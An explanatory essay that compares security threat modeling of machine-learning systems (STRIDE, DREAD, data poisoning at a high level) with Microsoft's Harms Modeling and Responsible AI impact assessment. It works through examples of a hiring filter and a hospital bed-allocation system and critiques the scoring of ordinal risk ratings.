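# Harms Modeling and Responsible-AI Impact Assessment Alongside Security Threat Modeling

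## What security threat modeling looks for

Threat modeling is a structured search for ways an attacker could compromise a system and for defenses against them. Software teams usually do it at design time, before there is much code to rewrite. Harms modeling and responsible-AI impact assessment are newer, and look for ways a system could hurt people, including when nobody attacks it and it works as designed. For example, a bank that uses a machine-learning model to screen loan applications needs a threat model because someone might steal the applicants' records or alter their scores. It may also need an impact assessment because the model could turn down the wrong people even if the records are secure. Companies and governments now run both kinds of analysis on artificial intelligence, often in separate teams.

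Threat modeling has the more settled method, and Microsoft did much to develop it. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set out its best-known checklist, STRIDE, in 1999. In January 2002, Bill Gates emailed all Microsoft employees to announce a "Trustworthy Computing" initiative. One early result was the Security Development Lifecycle, a sequence of security steps from training to incident response that includes threat modeling in the design step. This history comes from *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter of Miller and Heymann's textbook *Introduction to Software Security* (2023).

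### How a team builds a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the answers are good enough. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) applies threat modeling to a real system, owned by a European solar-power company that wanted to predict equipment failures.

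The team starts by drawing a diagram of the system, with shapes for outside parties, programs and data stores, and arrows for the data moving among them. At the solar company, sensors at the power stations send readings to a data-logging card. The card signs the readings cryptographically and forwards them to the company's own computers. The company labels the readings it wants to use for training and streams them to an outside machine-learning platform, which trains the model. Predictions come back to a dashboard, where employees use them to plan maintenance.

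Next the team marks the trust boundaries, the places where data passes from one party's control to another's. The arrow from the solar company to the outside platform crosses one. If a web form checks input only on the user's side of a boundary, an attacker who controls the user's computer can skip the check, so the server has to do the checking. In machine learning, the boundaries also extend to the training data, because whoever supplies it can influence what the model does. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guide for security design reviews, told engineers to assume that someone has already poisoned the training data or compromised its provider.

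Then the team asks what can go wrong at each point. Mauri and Damiani found two ways to corrupt the solar company's training data. An attacker could inject fake readings, or flip the labels on real ones so that the model learns to classify a failing machine as healthy. The card's signature guards against fake readings, because they wouldn't carry it. It doesn't protect the labels, because the company adds them after the card signs the readings. The diagram shows this gap, which a reviewer who knew only that "the data is signed" would have missed.

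After identifying the threats, the team decides how to handle each one. It can change the design so that the threat no longer applies, plan code that guards against it, or decide that it isn't serious enough to address. The team then checks the fixes, updates the diagram and repeats the process.

Most participants in a security threat modeling session are people who build the system. In *SecMLOps* (2026), which includes a threat analysis of a pedestrian-detection system, a security engineer runs the sessions, an architect maps the data flows, and a data scientist points out weaknesses specific to machine learning.

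### The six categories of STRIDE

Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with their threat models, wrote that the company used to ask developers to brainstorm what could go wrong and found that this went much better with some structure. STRIDE provides that structure by naming six kinds of threat, each of which violates one security property. The analyst considers all six for each part of the diagram.

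Security writing often refers to three of the properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, as the "CIA triad". *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines them for machine-learning systems. Confidentiality means that only authorized parties can access the data, the algorithm and the model. Integrity means that only authorized parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorized parties can use it.

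In the table below, the spoofing, tampering and denial-of-service examples come from Mauri and Damiani. The repudiation example comes from a practitioner's account, Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe the disclosure attack, and the last example comes from Marshall and colleagues.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Property it violates | Machine-learning example |
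|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone or something else | Authentication | An attacker's server poses as the training platform and receives a company's data |
| Tampering | Changes data or code | Integrity | An attacker flips the labels on training data |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation | Someone swaps the model in production and denies it, and no record settles the matter |
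| Information disclosure | Exposes data to people with no right to see it | Confidentiality | An attacker with a name and access to a face-recognition model reconstructs the person's face |
| Denial of service | Stops or degrades the service | Availability | An attacker adds so many random samples to the training data that the model learns nothing useful |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that nobody granted | Authorization | An attacker adds calculated noise to an input and so dictates the model's answer |

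The last row shows how broadly the categories can be applied. Marshall and colleagues class the attack as elevation of privilege because the attacker controls the model, even though nobody steals an administrator's password. When the noise only makes the model wrong at random, they class it as denial of service. Both classifications are reasonable, though not obvious from the category names.

None of the six STRIDE categories covers physical harm to the user. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* gives the hypothetical example of a medical device with a configuration error that puts the patient in physical danger, and half-seriously proposes a seventh letter, a D for "damage" or "danger". Each STRIDE category describes something that happens to the system, so the analyst has to remember to consider what happens to the patient as a consequence.

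### Harm, hazard, threat and risk

Writers on AI often use four words interchangeably that need to be kept distinct. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes this and returns to the meanings that safety and security engineers use.

A harm is a setback to the interests of a person, a group or society. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, with or without an attacker. Khlaaf's example is a language model whose output encodes bias that hurts some groups or favors others. Suppose a letting agency uses such a model to answer inquiries, and people with certain surnames get curt, unhelpful replies. The bias is the hazard, and the harm occurs when one of those people loses a flat because of it.

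A threat is a possible event, usually caused by an adversary, that would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone tampering with the language model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) is a threat. A threat can produce a hazard; for example, a saboteur might alter the weights to make the model biased. But the model could also pick up the same bias from its training data, without any sabotage. Khlaaf therefore allows that a threat can count as one type of hazard, though a hazard is not a type of threat.

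Risk is a hazard or a threat together with a judgment of how severe and how likely it is. Khlaaf rates the biased model "critical" for severity and "occasional" for likelihood, which on her scale means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Security teams do something similar, and *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), from the same textbook as the medical-device example, gives the usual formula:

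risk = likelihood × impact

The formula is less exact than it looks. Mauri and Damiani scored the solar company's threats with DREAD, a method that rates each threat from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as potential damage and the number of users affected. Tampering with the training data scored an average of 4.4, and tampering with the trained model 5.2. They warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective.

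Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide to threat modeling for AI, advises against ranking risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, because even rare failures can happen often at scale. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions will occur 2,000 times a day in a service that handles two billion interactions a day. Microsoft recommends that teams set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. People can handle rare failures, but frequent ones need automatic controls.

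### The 2019 split between intentional and unintentional failures

By 2019, researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine-learning systems, and a second literature covered systems that fail without an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard catalogued both kinds of failure, sorting them by intent. Intentional failures involve an active adversary, while unintentional failures occur when a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

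The catalogue lists eleven intentional failures and labels each with the part of the CIA triad it compromises, so all eleven fit into STRIDE, at least loosely. Membership inference is a borderline case. The attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal, say, that the person was a patient at a certain hospital. Marshall and colleagues include the attack in their threat modeling guide, but call it a privacy issue and leave the response to Microsoft's privacy staff.

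Surprisingly, seven of the eleven attacks on the list don't violate the traditional notion of access or authorization, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues. In one experiment they cite, researchers slipped malicious samples into the data for a model that sets doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant. Poisoning 8% of the data changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. In another experiment, researchers copied a credit-risk model in ten minutes by sending it 1,150 ordinary queries.

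The Shostack + Friends Blog criticizes the catalogue's access column, calling it a "poster child" for drawing diagrams. The complaint seems fair, because the same attack may or may not involve a break-in, and only a diagram can show which. In one of the catalogue's examples, noise added to an X-ray makes a normal scan read as abnormal. An attacker who submits the image breaks no rule, but one who alters it on its way from a hospital's scanner to the hospital's classifier has to break in to reach it.

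The six unintentional failures all have a different label, "safety of the system", and STRIDE has no place for them as they stand. They include an image recognizer that fails in fog, a game-playing agent that learns to avoid lava but blunders into it once the lava has moved slightly, and a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. The robot fits the definition of an unintentional failure well because it does what its reward specifies, but the image recognizer doesn't fit, because misreading a foggy picture is a mistake and not a "formally correct" outcome. The unintentional half of the catalogue therefore mixes mistakes with harmful behavior that meets the specification, and intent can't separate the two because neither is intentional.

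Microsoft's security tools focus on deliberate attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the company's engineers now had a threat model to apply to machine-learning systems before deployment. Microsoft released a severity guide for triaging vulnerabilities alongside it. Mauri and Damiani note that the guide concentrates on intentional malicious behavior.

### Four situations

Sorting by intent gives two boxes. There are at least four situations to put in them.

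| Situation | Example | Adversary? | Security property lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the system | Someone poisons the data behind a drug-dosing model | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse of a system whose defenses hold | A partner with valid access uses a face-recognition service to make deepfakes | Yes | No |
| Error | An image recognizer fails in fog | No | Sometimes |
| Harm from a system that meets its specification | A driverless car takes the correct lane for its turn and forces another driver to brake hard | No | No |

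The deepfake case comes from Marshall and colleagues, who admit to "a gray area" around access that is authenticated but inappropriate. That area is wide enough to include some of what Siva Kumar and colleagues list as attacks. They classify "reprogramming" as an attack on integrity and availability, and in their scenario a spammer gets a photo service's image classifier to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The spammer sends only permitted queries, so this could equally be called misuse.

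Misuse can also be unintentional. Microsoft's guide to threat modeling for AI describes users who mistake a model's output for expert judgment or assume safeguards exist where they don't. These cases belong with errors when the question is who the adversary is.

The driverless car example is adapted from Khlaaf. The car meets its specification, which says that it shall position itself in the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. Avoiding the hard braking takes a second requirement, that the car must not cross into another lane if that would make any other road user at legal speed brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. According to Khlaaf, safety engineers derive the second requirement from the harm a system can do while it satisfies the first. Testing the car against its original specification would not reveal the problem.

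The presence of an adversary does not reliably separate threat modeling from harm analysis, though people often explain the difference that way. Harm analysis does cover cases with no adversary, such as errors and systems that hurt people while meeting their specifications. But it also covers deliberate misuse, such as a fake video, where there is an adversary and the victim is the person shown. A system can also lose a security property such as confidentiality without an adversary. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, gives the example of a model that inadvertently memorizes credit card numbers from its training data.

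It is better to separate security from safety by what the analyst is trying to protect. Khlaaf describes security as protecting a system from its surroundings and safety as the reverse, and she argues that threat models are the wrong tool for finding harms. Microsoft has moved toward this distinction too. Its AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, dropped intent as the main division when it catalogued the failures of AI agents in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The team now defines a security failure as a loss of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Safety failures often harm users or society, and the team's example is a system that serves some users worse than others without being instructed to.

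The letting agency's language model is a failure of that second type, and it would pass a security review. Mauri and Damiani rewrote the six properties behind STRIDE for machine learning, and the model can satisfy all six while still sending some applicants the curt replies. Its answers verifiably come from it, and nobody can deny that they do. No outsider has altered its data or weights. It exposes nothing except its inputs and outputs, only authorized people can query it, and its answers are useful and clearly not noise.

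Threat modelers do consider harm to people. *SecMLOps* traces spoofing through to pedestrians whom the system fails to detect, and Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to list the actions of a product that could injure a customer. In both cases the injury results from an attack. Microsoft's guide for AI goes further and lists user safety as an asset to protect, alongside private data. A team that follows that advice will look for harms that no attacker causes, and STRIDE has no prompts for finding them.

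## Microsoft's Harms Modeling worksheet

Harms Modeling supplies the prompts that STRIDE lacks. A product team lists the people its technology could hurt, describes how, and rates each harm on a worksheet. Microsoft's Ethics & Society group, which employed psychologists and ethicists as well as engineers, released the exercise as part of a toolkit. In the launch article, *Responsible innovation*, the group's head explained that coworkers often assumed they agreed on what "harm" meant and later found out they didn't. The group therefore drew up a shared list of harms. The article calls Harms Modeling the "ethical equivalent" of threat modeling and "more of an art than science".

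The method draws mainly on two sources. Its questions about who a technology affects and how those people could benefit or suffer come from Value Sensitive Design, an approach that starts from what they care about. The idea that some of the harms are violations of rights comes from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Microsoft still maintains its overview of the method and updated a product name on the page between the July 2025 version and May 2026, but the entry is now only a few lines long. In it, Microsoft calls Harms Modeling an "informal framework" and again compares it to threat modeling. Microsoft has also removed a companion method, Community Jury, which was still part of its *Responsible innovation* toolkit in October 2024. In a Community Jury, people whom a product would affect question the team and help shape the design.

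### From stakeholders to sentences

The exercise in Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* starts with the technology's purpose and use cases. Suppose a retail chain wants a filter that ranks job applications so its recruiters only have to read the top fifth.

Next, the team lists four kinds of stakeholder. Project sponsors are the executives who approve and pay for the filter, and tech builders are the people who design and program it. Direct and indirect stakeholders include the recruiters who use the ranking and the applicants who never see it. Microsoft's definition of this group also covers bystanders, future generations and even sacred places. The team lists marginalized populations, such as older people and ethnic minorities, separately because technology often affects them differently or more severely. An older applicant therefore appears on the list twice, which is not a problem.

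The team then describes possible harms by filling in four sentence templates. For the hiring filter, the results might look like this:

| Template | Sentence for the hiring filter |
|---|---|
| Intended use | If recruiters used the ranking to choose whom to interview, women could lose interviews to less qualified men. |
| Unintended use | If a store manager tried to use the ranking to choose whom to lay off, employees could lose their jobs over a score that says nothing about their work. |
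| System error | If the filter failed to read a two-column résumé, a qualified applicant could get a rejection. |
| Misuse | A recruiter who is stalking someone could use the filter's search box to find that person's address. |

In the misuse template, the team names a malicious actor, such as the stalker in the example. A security review could easily miss him because he has valid access. But none of the four template sentences prompts the team to consider an attacker who tampers with the filter's training data without using any of the system's features, so the chain would still need a threat model.

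Microsoft recommends that developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers do the exercise together. This group is broader than in most threat modeling sessions, but its members may all work for the company, and none may have experienced the harms they are assessing, such as losing a job because of a filter. The launch article acknowledges that a team's moral imagination is "still our imagination" and recommends Community Jury as a remedy, with a neutral moderator and sessions of at least 90 minutes. A team without a jury can still use evidence of how similar systems have affected people. C2PA's *Harms Modelling*, which applies the approach to a technical standard for tracing the origin of media, combines such evidence for different social groups with knowledge of the system.

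### Ten types of harm

Microsoft lists ten types of harm in four categories to help teams think of harms. Most of the examples below come from a condensed copy that the GitHub user johnmaeda posted in 2023. That copy mistakenly repeats the economic examples under dignity loss, so the dignity example comes from *List of Harms*, an adaptation of Microsoft's framework on Hilde Weerts's website.

| Category | Type of harm | Example |
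|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical or infrastructure damage | An automatic door fails to detect a wheelchair |
| | Emotional or psychological distress | Someone relies on a chatbot for mental health counseling |
| Denial of consequential services | Opportunity loss | A hiring system recommends fewer people with female names |
| | Economic loss | A lender charges higher rates in poorer areas |
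| Infringement on human rights | Dignity loss | Poorly paid workers label large amounts of graphic material to train a model |
| | Liberty loss | A court relies on an automated prison sentence that nobody can explain |
| | Privacy loss | Task-tracking software infers that an employee is having an affair |
| | Environmental impact | Toxic materials from discarded devices reach the water supply |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation | Synthetic speech sways an election |
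| | Social detriment | An image search for "CEO" reinforces a stereotype |

Only the election example needs someone who intends to deceive. Even the privacy example involves no leak, because the software infers the affair from data it is allowed to have.

Microsoft's more detailed list, as johnmaeda condensed it, mixes harms with hazards. Under physical injury, for example, the "Harm" column includes the hazard "inadequate fail-safes". A team could write that down without asking who gets hurt. *List of Harms* avoids this by putting hazards and harms in separate columns, with "inadequate testing" as the hazard and "injury" as the harm.

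Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, present a much longer list called HARM66+, which has more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories. Some concern people, and others concern things such as ecosystems, infrastructure and institutions. In one example, a university uses AI to grade essays. The usual checks cover data quality, bias and security, while the longer list also prompts reviewers to consider stress from unexplained grades and a loss of trust in the university's degrees.

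A longer list of harm types gives a team more prompts, but the types also overlap more. Khan and Prithula designed their types to be mutually exclusive, yet privacy appears as "surveillance and privacy" in one category and as the loss of medical, social and financial privacy in another. A team that counted entries would therefore count some harms twice.

### Rating the hiring filter

The team rates each type of harm on four factors: severity (how badly it affects someone), scale (how many people it reaches), probability (how likely it is) and frequency (how often it happens). A fifth column gives the overall potential for harm. In Microsoft's sample worksheet, this potential is high for emotional distress, privacy loss and manipulation, moderate for dignity loss and social detriment, and low for the other five types.

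Two types of harm from the hiring filter show how the ratings work. The filter learned from the chain's past hires, most of whom were men, so it may rank women lower. This opportunity loss is moderately severe because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. Its scale is high because it could affect every woman who applies. The team rates the probability as moderate because it removed names from the training data but left other clues to an applicant's sex. Frequency is low because few people apply more than once.

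The filter might also infer from a gap in an applicant's work history that they have been seriously ill, and show this to the recruiter. The severity of this privacy loss is high for an applicant who chose not to disclose the illness. The scale is low because few applicants have such a gap. The probability is high because the inference is easy to make, and the frequency is again low.

| Type of harm | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency | Overall potential |
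|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity loss | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low | ? |
| Privacy loss | High | Low | High | Low | ? |

Microsoft gives no rule for filling in the last column. Its note on the sample worksheet says only that the summary is the outcome of "a qualitative assessment" and helps the team prioritize mitigations. johnmaeda's copy is part of a draft prompt that instructs a language model to fill in the worksheet. The prompt asks for a "summarizing score" that depends on the four ratings, but doesn't explain how to determine it.

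### Why averaging the ratings fails

The labels only put ratings in order, from low to moderate to high. A team in a hurry will probably still turn them into numbers and take the average. With low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the two harms tie at 2.0. Other ascending numbers fit the labels equally well, and either harm can score higher depending on which numbers the team picks.

| Numbers for low, moderate and high | Opportunity loss | Privacy loss |
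|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |

The filter is the same in every row. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that an ordinal scale, which only ranks things, doesn't support addition or multiplication. People will multiply 3 by 1 even though they would never multiply "high risk" by "low severity", the labels those numbers stand for.

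Coarse ratings can also reverse the order of two risks before anyone does arithmetic with the ratings. Krisper retells an example that applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the larger spill ranks as the higher risk. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A worksheet with three or four labels could similarly underrate software that does a little damage to a great many people.

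*Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit*, from the American technology policy organization SCSP, tells teams to score severity and likelihood, then multiply the two. Teams with the same scores will at least get the same answer, but the multiplication still treats labels as quantities.

Krisper recommends replacing the labels with estimated quantities, using ranges to show the uncertainty. This suits fuel leaks, and it would suit parts of the hiring filter too, since one can use the chain to estimate how many women would lose interviews. It's much harder to see what unit would measure dignity loss.

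Another option is to take the maximum rating, which only requires that the ratings can be ranked. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) does this for medical advice that AI gives to patients. It rates severity from 0 to 5, with written examples for several levels. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. An answer's overall risk is its highest severity rating in any category. A separate count shows how many categories of risk are present, so an answer with several problems still stands out.

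Taking the maximum wouldn't work across Microsoft's four columns, because they measure different things. A trivial annoyance that was certain to happen would rate "high" for probability and therefore "high" overall. But a team could use the maximum to compare severity ratings across the ten types of harm. It could also borrow the idea of writing down what each level means.

However, Microsoft never tells teams to calculate anything. If the overall rating is the team's judgment after a discussion, the objections to averaging don't apply. But another team could reach a different judgment from the same four ratings, and a reader of the worksheet couldn't tell why. A sentence of explanation beside each overall rating would help more than a formula.

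For the hiring filter, that sentence might mention that the privacy loss can't be undone, which none of the worksheet's four ratings captures. If the chain noticed in time, it could rerun the filter and invite the women it wrongly rejected, but it can't make a recruiter forget that an applicant was ill. Khan and Prithula argue that harms are worse when they last longer or can't be undone, which seems a good reason to put the privacy loss first.

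### Ranking harms by who suffers them

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to rank harms using only the order of their severity. They apply their method to past incidents instead of a product in development. They use 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository, classified with categories from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024). Each annotation records a type of harm and a group that suffered it.

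Vei and colleagues put nine groups in order of severity, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9. For each category of harm, they work out what share of the annotations falls on each group. They then plot the groups' ranks against the cumulative shares and take the area under the curve as the category's score. With nine groups, the area simplifies to:

score = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

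Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73 each. Autonomy harms, which include identity theft and loss of copyright, scored 0.53, and financial and business harms came last at 0.51.

The method still has the problem with averages. Vei and colleagues chose an ordinal scale because nobody can say whether the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, but averaging the ranks treats every step as equal. The average also hides how the harm is distributed, although the score is supposed to show how concentrated severe harm is. A category scores 0.5 whether it falls entirely on the middle group or half on the lowest group and half on the highest.

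The order of the groups matters even more. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative, and it places vulnerable groups seventh, below the government and the general public. Human rights harms had the highest counts in the data, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but they scored only 0.67 because users rank sixth and vulnerable groups seventh. Political and economic harms, which fall mostly on groups at the top of the list, scored highest.

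Vei and colleagues tested the ranking of the categories by swapping randomly chosen neighbors in the order up to five times, and it hardly changed. Deleting 80% of the annotations at random didn't change which categories came first and last. Missing data and small disagreements about the order therefore have little effect on the result, but larger disagreements can change it more. When Vei and colleagues considered every possible order, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Their illustrative order gives that category 0.85, which is almost the worst case. Someone who thinks that harm to a disabled person is graver than harm to a government department could get quite a different ranking.

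### Microsoft's current list of AI harms

Microsoft's design guidance for AI products now uses a different classification. *Types of AI harm* lists six categories: inaccurate output, incomplete output, biased output, inappropriate or unsafe output, non-transparent output, and overreliance (users accepting what the AI produces without checking it). Most of these are faults in the output, so they are closer to hazards than to harms. "Biased output" describes the hiring filter well, but the list omits the lost interview, loss of liberty, and environmental damage.

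The newer list is easier to act on. A designer can label AI content, show its sources or prompt the user to check it, whereas "erosion of social and democratic structures" doesn't suggest any particular change to a screen. In Microsoft's design reviews, a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails, whatever its overall score. A cutoff like this only requires that higher scores mean better performance.

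But the guidance relies heavily on users to report problems, and the people whom the hiring filter hurts aren't its users. Microsoft notes that bias often doesn't show in a single output and may emerge only as a pattern across many. Each ranking looks plausible to the recruiter, and the rejected applicant never sees it and so can't report it. The older exercise has loose ratings, but it requires the team to list that applicant as a stakeholder before building anything. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, part of its training on generative AI, recommends documenting the team's findings with the company's formal impact assessment.

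## Microsoft's impact assessment, worked on a hospital bed system

Unlike Harms Modeling, which is informal, an impact assessment is required for every AI system under Microsoft's rulebook for building AI, the Responsible AI Standard. Under the public version (Microsoft, 2022), a team completes the assessment early, typically while defining the product, and needs its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team then updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

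More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the 2022 version of the Standard, according to Microsoft's reference guide. The Standard divides the company's six AI principles into 17 Goals, most of them with a list of requirements. Accountability, for instance, has five Goals, including data governance and human oversight. The impact assessment is the first Goal, and a team uses it to work out which of the other Goals apply to its system.

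Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) illustrates the process with an imaginary system called HEROS (Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System). HEROS predicts how long a patient will stay in the hospital. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing, and administrators use them to schedule nurses' shifts. The model was trained on one hospital's records of patients' medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay, and past staffing.

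### Five uses of HEROS

The team starts by listing every use it can think of, "no matter how outlandish", and sorts them into three categories. Intended uses are those the team designs and tests for. Unsupported uses are those it can foresee but hasn't designed or tested for, or those it advises customers to avoid. Misuse covers hacking the system, using it to cause harm, and using it wrongly by mistake.

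| Use of HEROS | Category |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff allocate beds to surgery patients | Intended |
| Administrators schedule work shifts | Intended |
| Staff deny patients treatment because the system predicts a full hospital | Unsupported |
| Insurers deny benefits for stays that run longer than the system predicted | Unsupported |
| Staff hack into the system to change nurses' shifts | Misuse |

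The insurer could arguably go under misuse, since denying someone benefits because of a prediction uses the system to cause harm. The choice affects how much attention the insurer gets, because the template in Microsoft (2022) has one box for listing unsupported uses, while for misuse the team has to describe how it could hurt each stakeholder and whether it would be worse for marginalized groups. The guide doesn't discuss the insurer again after sorting the uses.

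Next, the team checks all five uses against the company's Restricted Uses and Sensitive Uses. Restricted Uses are subject to specific limits, usually on development or deployment, and the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's internal AI rules, updates the list periodically. None of the five is on it. A use is Sensitive if it meets any of three triggers:

- It could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare, housing or employment.
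- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

The HEROS team decides that all five uses are Sensitive and submits the system for review. The guide doesn't match each use to a trigger, but bed allocation clearly affects access to healthcare, and a patient who leaves too early could be injured. The triggers also apply to misuse, so a system can need a review because of a use its makers forbid.

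### From stakeholders to Goals

The team then considers each intended use separately. For bed allocation, it works through ten prompts about stakeholders. Six cover people who deal with the system directly, such as end users, builders, malicious actors and decision subjects (the people the system makes predictions about). The other four cover communities, bystanders, regulators and civil society groups, and people connected to other stakeholders, such as relatives.

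One team member suggests that patients are the end users. A colleague disagrees because end users operate the system, and patients don't. The team settles on hospital staff as end users and patients as decision subjects. It lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery, partly because the model may predict less accurately for emergency patients, whose medical history is sometimes unavailable. The team leaves out past patients, reasoning that their data is anonymous and that the finished system can't affect them.

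For each stakeholder, the team writes down possible benefits and harms. For example, a patient with scheduled surgery might find it easier to arrange childcare after learning how long the stay will be. To help teams think of harms, Microsoft provides a prompt for almost every Goal, usually with an example from HEROS. Later, the team collects its harms in a table and matches them to Goals, whose requirements serve as the mitigation. Five of the guide's examples follow, matched to Goals.

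| Possible harm | Goal | Part of what the Goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| HEROS allocates beds without human approval, and a wrong prediction disrupts a patient's recovery | A5: human oversight and control | Test whether staff can oversee and override the system in realistic conditions |
| Staff misinterpret a prediction and give a patient too short a stay | T1: intelligibility | Test whether staff can interpret the predictions |
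| Managers misunderstand what HEROS is for and use it to deny treatment | T2: communication | Publish the system's intended uses and limitations |
| The system goes down during an emergency | RS2: failures and remediations | Build a fallback and estimate how long it takes to start using it |
| The hospital changes its practices, and the predictions become less accurate | RS3: ongoing monitoring | Keep evaluating the system after release |

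None of these harms requires an attacker, although an attacker could cause the outage. If no Goal fits a harm, the team has to come up with its own mitigation. Finally, the reviewers sign off and confirm that people with different expertise, such as engineers, designers and data scientists, contributed to the document, but they don't have to confirm that the team spoke to a patient.

### Patients who went home early

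The guide's most important example comes from its prompt on whether the system could allocate resources differently to different demographic groups. Patients from low-income backgrounds may have a history of short hospital stays for financial reasons. HEROS may therefore predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill, and they may lose access to a bed.

Suppose a patient needs five days to recover from an operation but goes home after three because she can't afford to miss more work. The hospital records a three-day stay. The model learns from many records like hers, and when a similar patient comes in for the same operation, it predicts three days. Staff plan to give the bed to someone else on the fourth day. The second patient might have found a way to stay for five days, but the hospital no longer has a bed for him.

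In this example, the records are accurate and the model has learned the pattern in them correctly. However, the records show how long patients stayed, and staff need to know how long patients should stay. These are probably close for most patients but not for those who leave because of money, and the model can't distinguish the two groups.

Deleting patients' incomes from the training data wouldn't help, because the guide's description of the data doesn't include income. The model could learn the pattern from a patient's earlier stays, if the medical history includes them, or from illnesses that are more common among poor people.

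The team considers two Goals for this harm. F1 covers systems that work less well for some groups, and F2 covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities in areas such as healthcare, housing and employment. The guide is inconsistent about F1. In the harms prompts, Microsoft states that the quality-of-service harm doesn't apply to HEROS, but when the team looks for a mitigation, it finds F1 a good fit. The team chooses F2 because HEROS is meant to allocate healthcare resources. It plans to evaluate the data and the system's performance for low-income patients, and to reassess the design if it detects disparities in the predictions or in who gets a bed.

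HEROS is a teaching example, so it isn't evidence that real teams find harms like this one. The prompt raises the general issue of demographic groups, but someone taking part in the assessment still has to know that poorer patients sometimes leave early. A nurse might know this, but a data scientist looking at the records would see only patients who seem to recover quickly. Under F2, Microsoft recommends but doesn't require that teams work with experts in the field and with members of the groups at risk.

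### What Goal F2 requires

An example with invented numbers shows why the team has to compare groups. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 patients' cases and judge how long each patient needed to stay. The team then counts how many of the model's predictions were far too short.

| Patients (invented numbers) | Number | Stay badly underpredicted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on low incomes | 800 | 40 | 5% |
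| On low incomes | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

Low-income patients make up a fifth of all patients but account for more than half of the errors, and their error rate is five times the rate for everyone else. The overall rate of 9% doesn't show this disparity and might look good enough for release.

Under F2, the team has to set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. Microsoft doesn't specify a number, and the team can use either an absolute or a relative difference. If everyone whose stay is badly underpredicted loses their bed too soon, 75% of low-income patients keep a bed for long enough, compared with 95% of other patients. If a redesign cut the error rates to 10% and 2%, those figures would rise to 90% and 98%. The two groups would look almost equal, with the gap down from 20 percentage points to 8, but low-income patients would still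 be five times as likely to lose a bed too soon.

The result also depends on what the team compares the predictions with. The invented numbers compare them with clinicians' judgment of how long each patient needed to stay. A team in a hurry would probably use the recorded stays, because it already has them. Most of the 50 errors could then disappear, since the model predicted that these patients would leave early and they did. The team could carry out the guide's mitigation, find no disparity in performance, and release a system that is still harmful.

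The guide allows a team to match a harm to more than one Goal, and the HEROS team would have done better to choose A3 as well as F2 here. Under A3, which concerns whether a system is fit for its purpose, Microsoft requires teams to document how well a model's output represents what it is supposed to represent. A team that did this carefully would have to write down that a recorded stay is a poor measure of medical need for some patients.

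F2 also requires the team to check whether its data covers the groups at risk and to collect more if it doesn't. For HEROS, this would mean getting patients' incomes, or a close proxy, which a hospital may be reluctant to share. If the evaluation shows a gap, the team reassesses the design, including the training data and the features (the facts about each patient that the model uses). It could train the model on the stays that clinicians judged necessary, or remove the lengths of earlier stays from the features.

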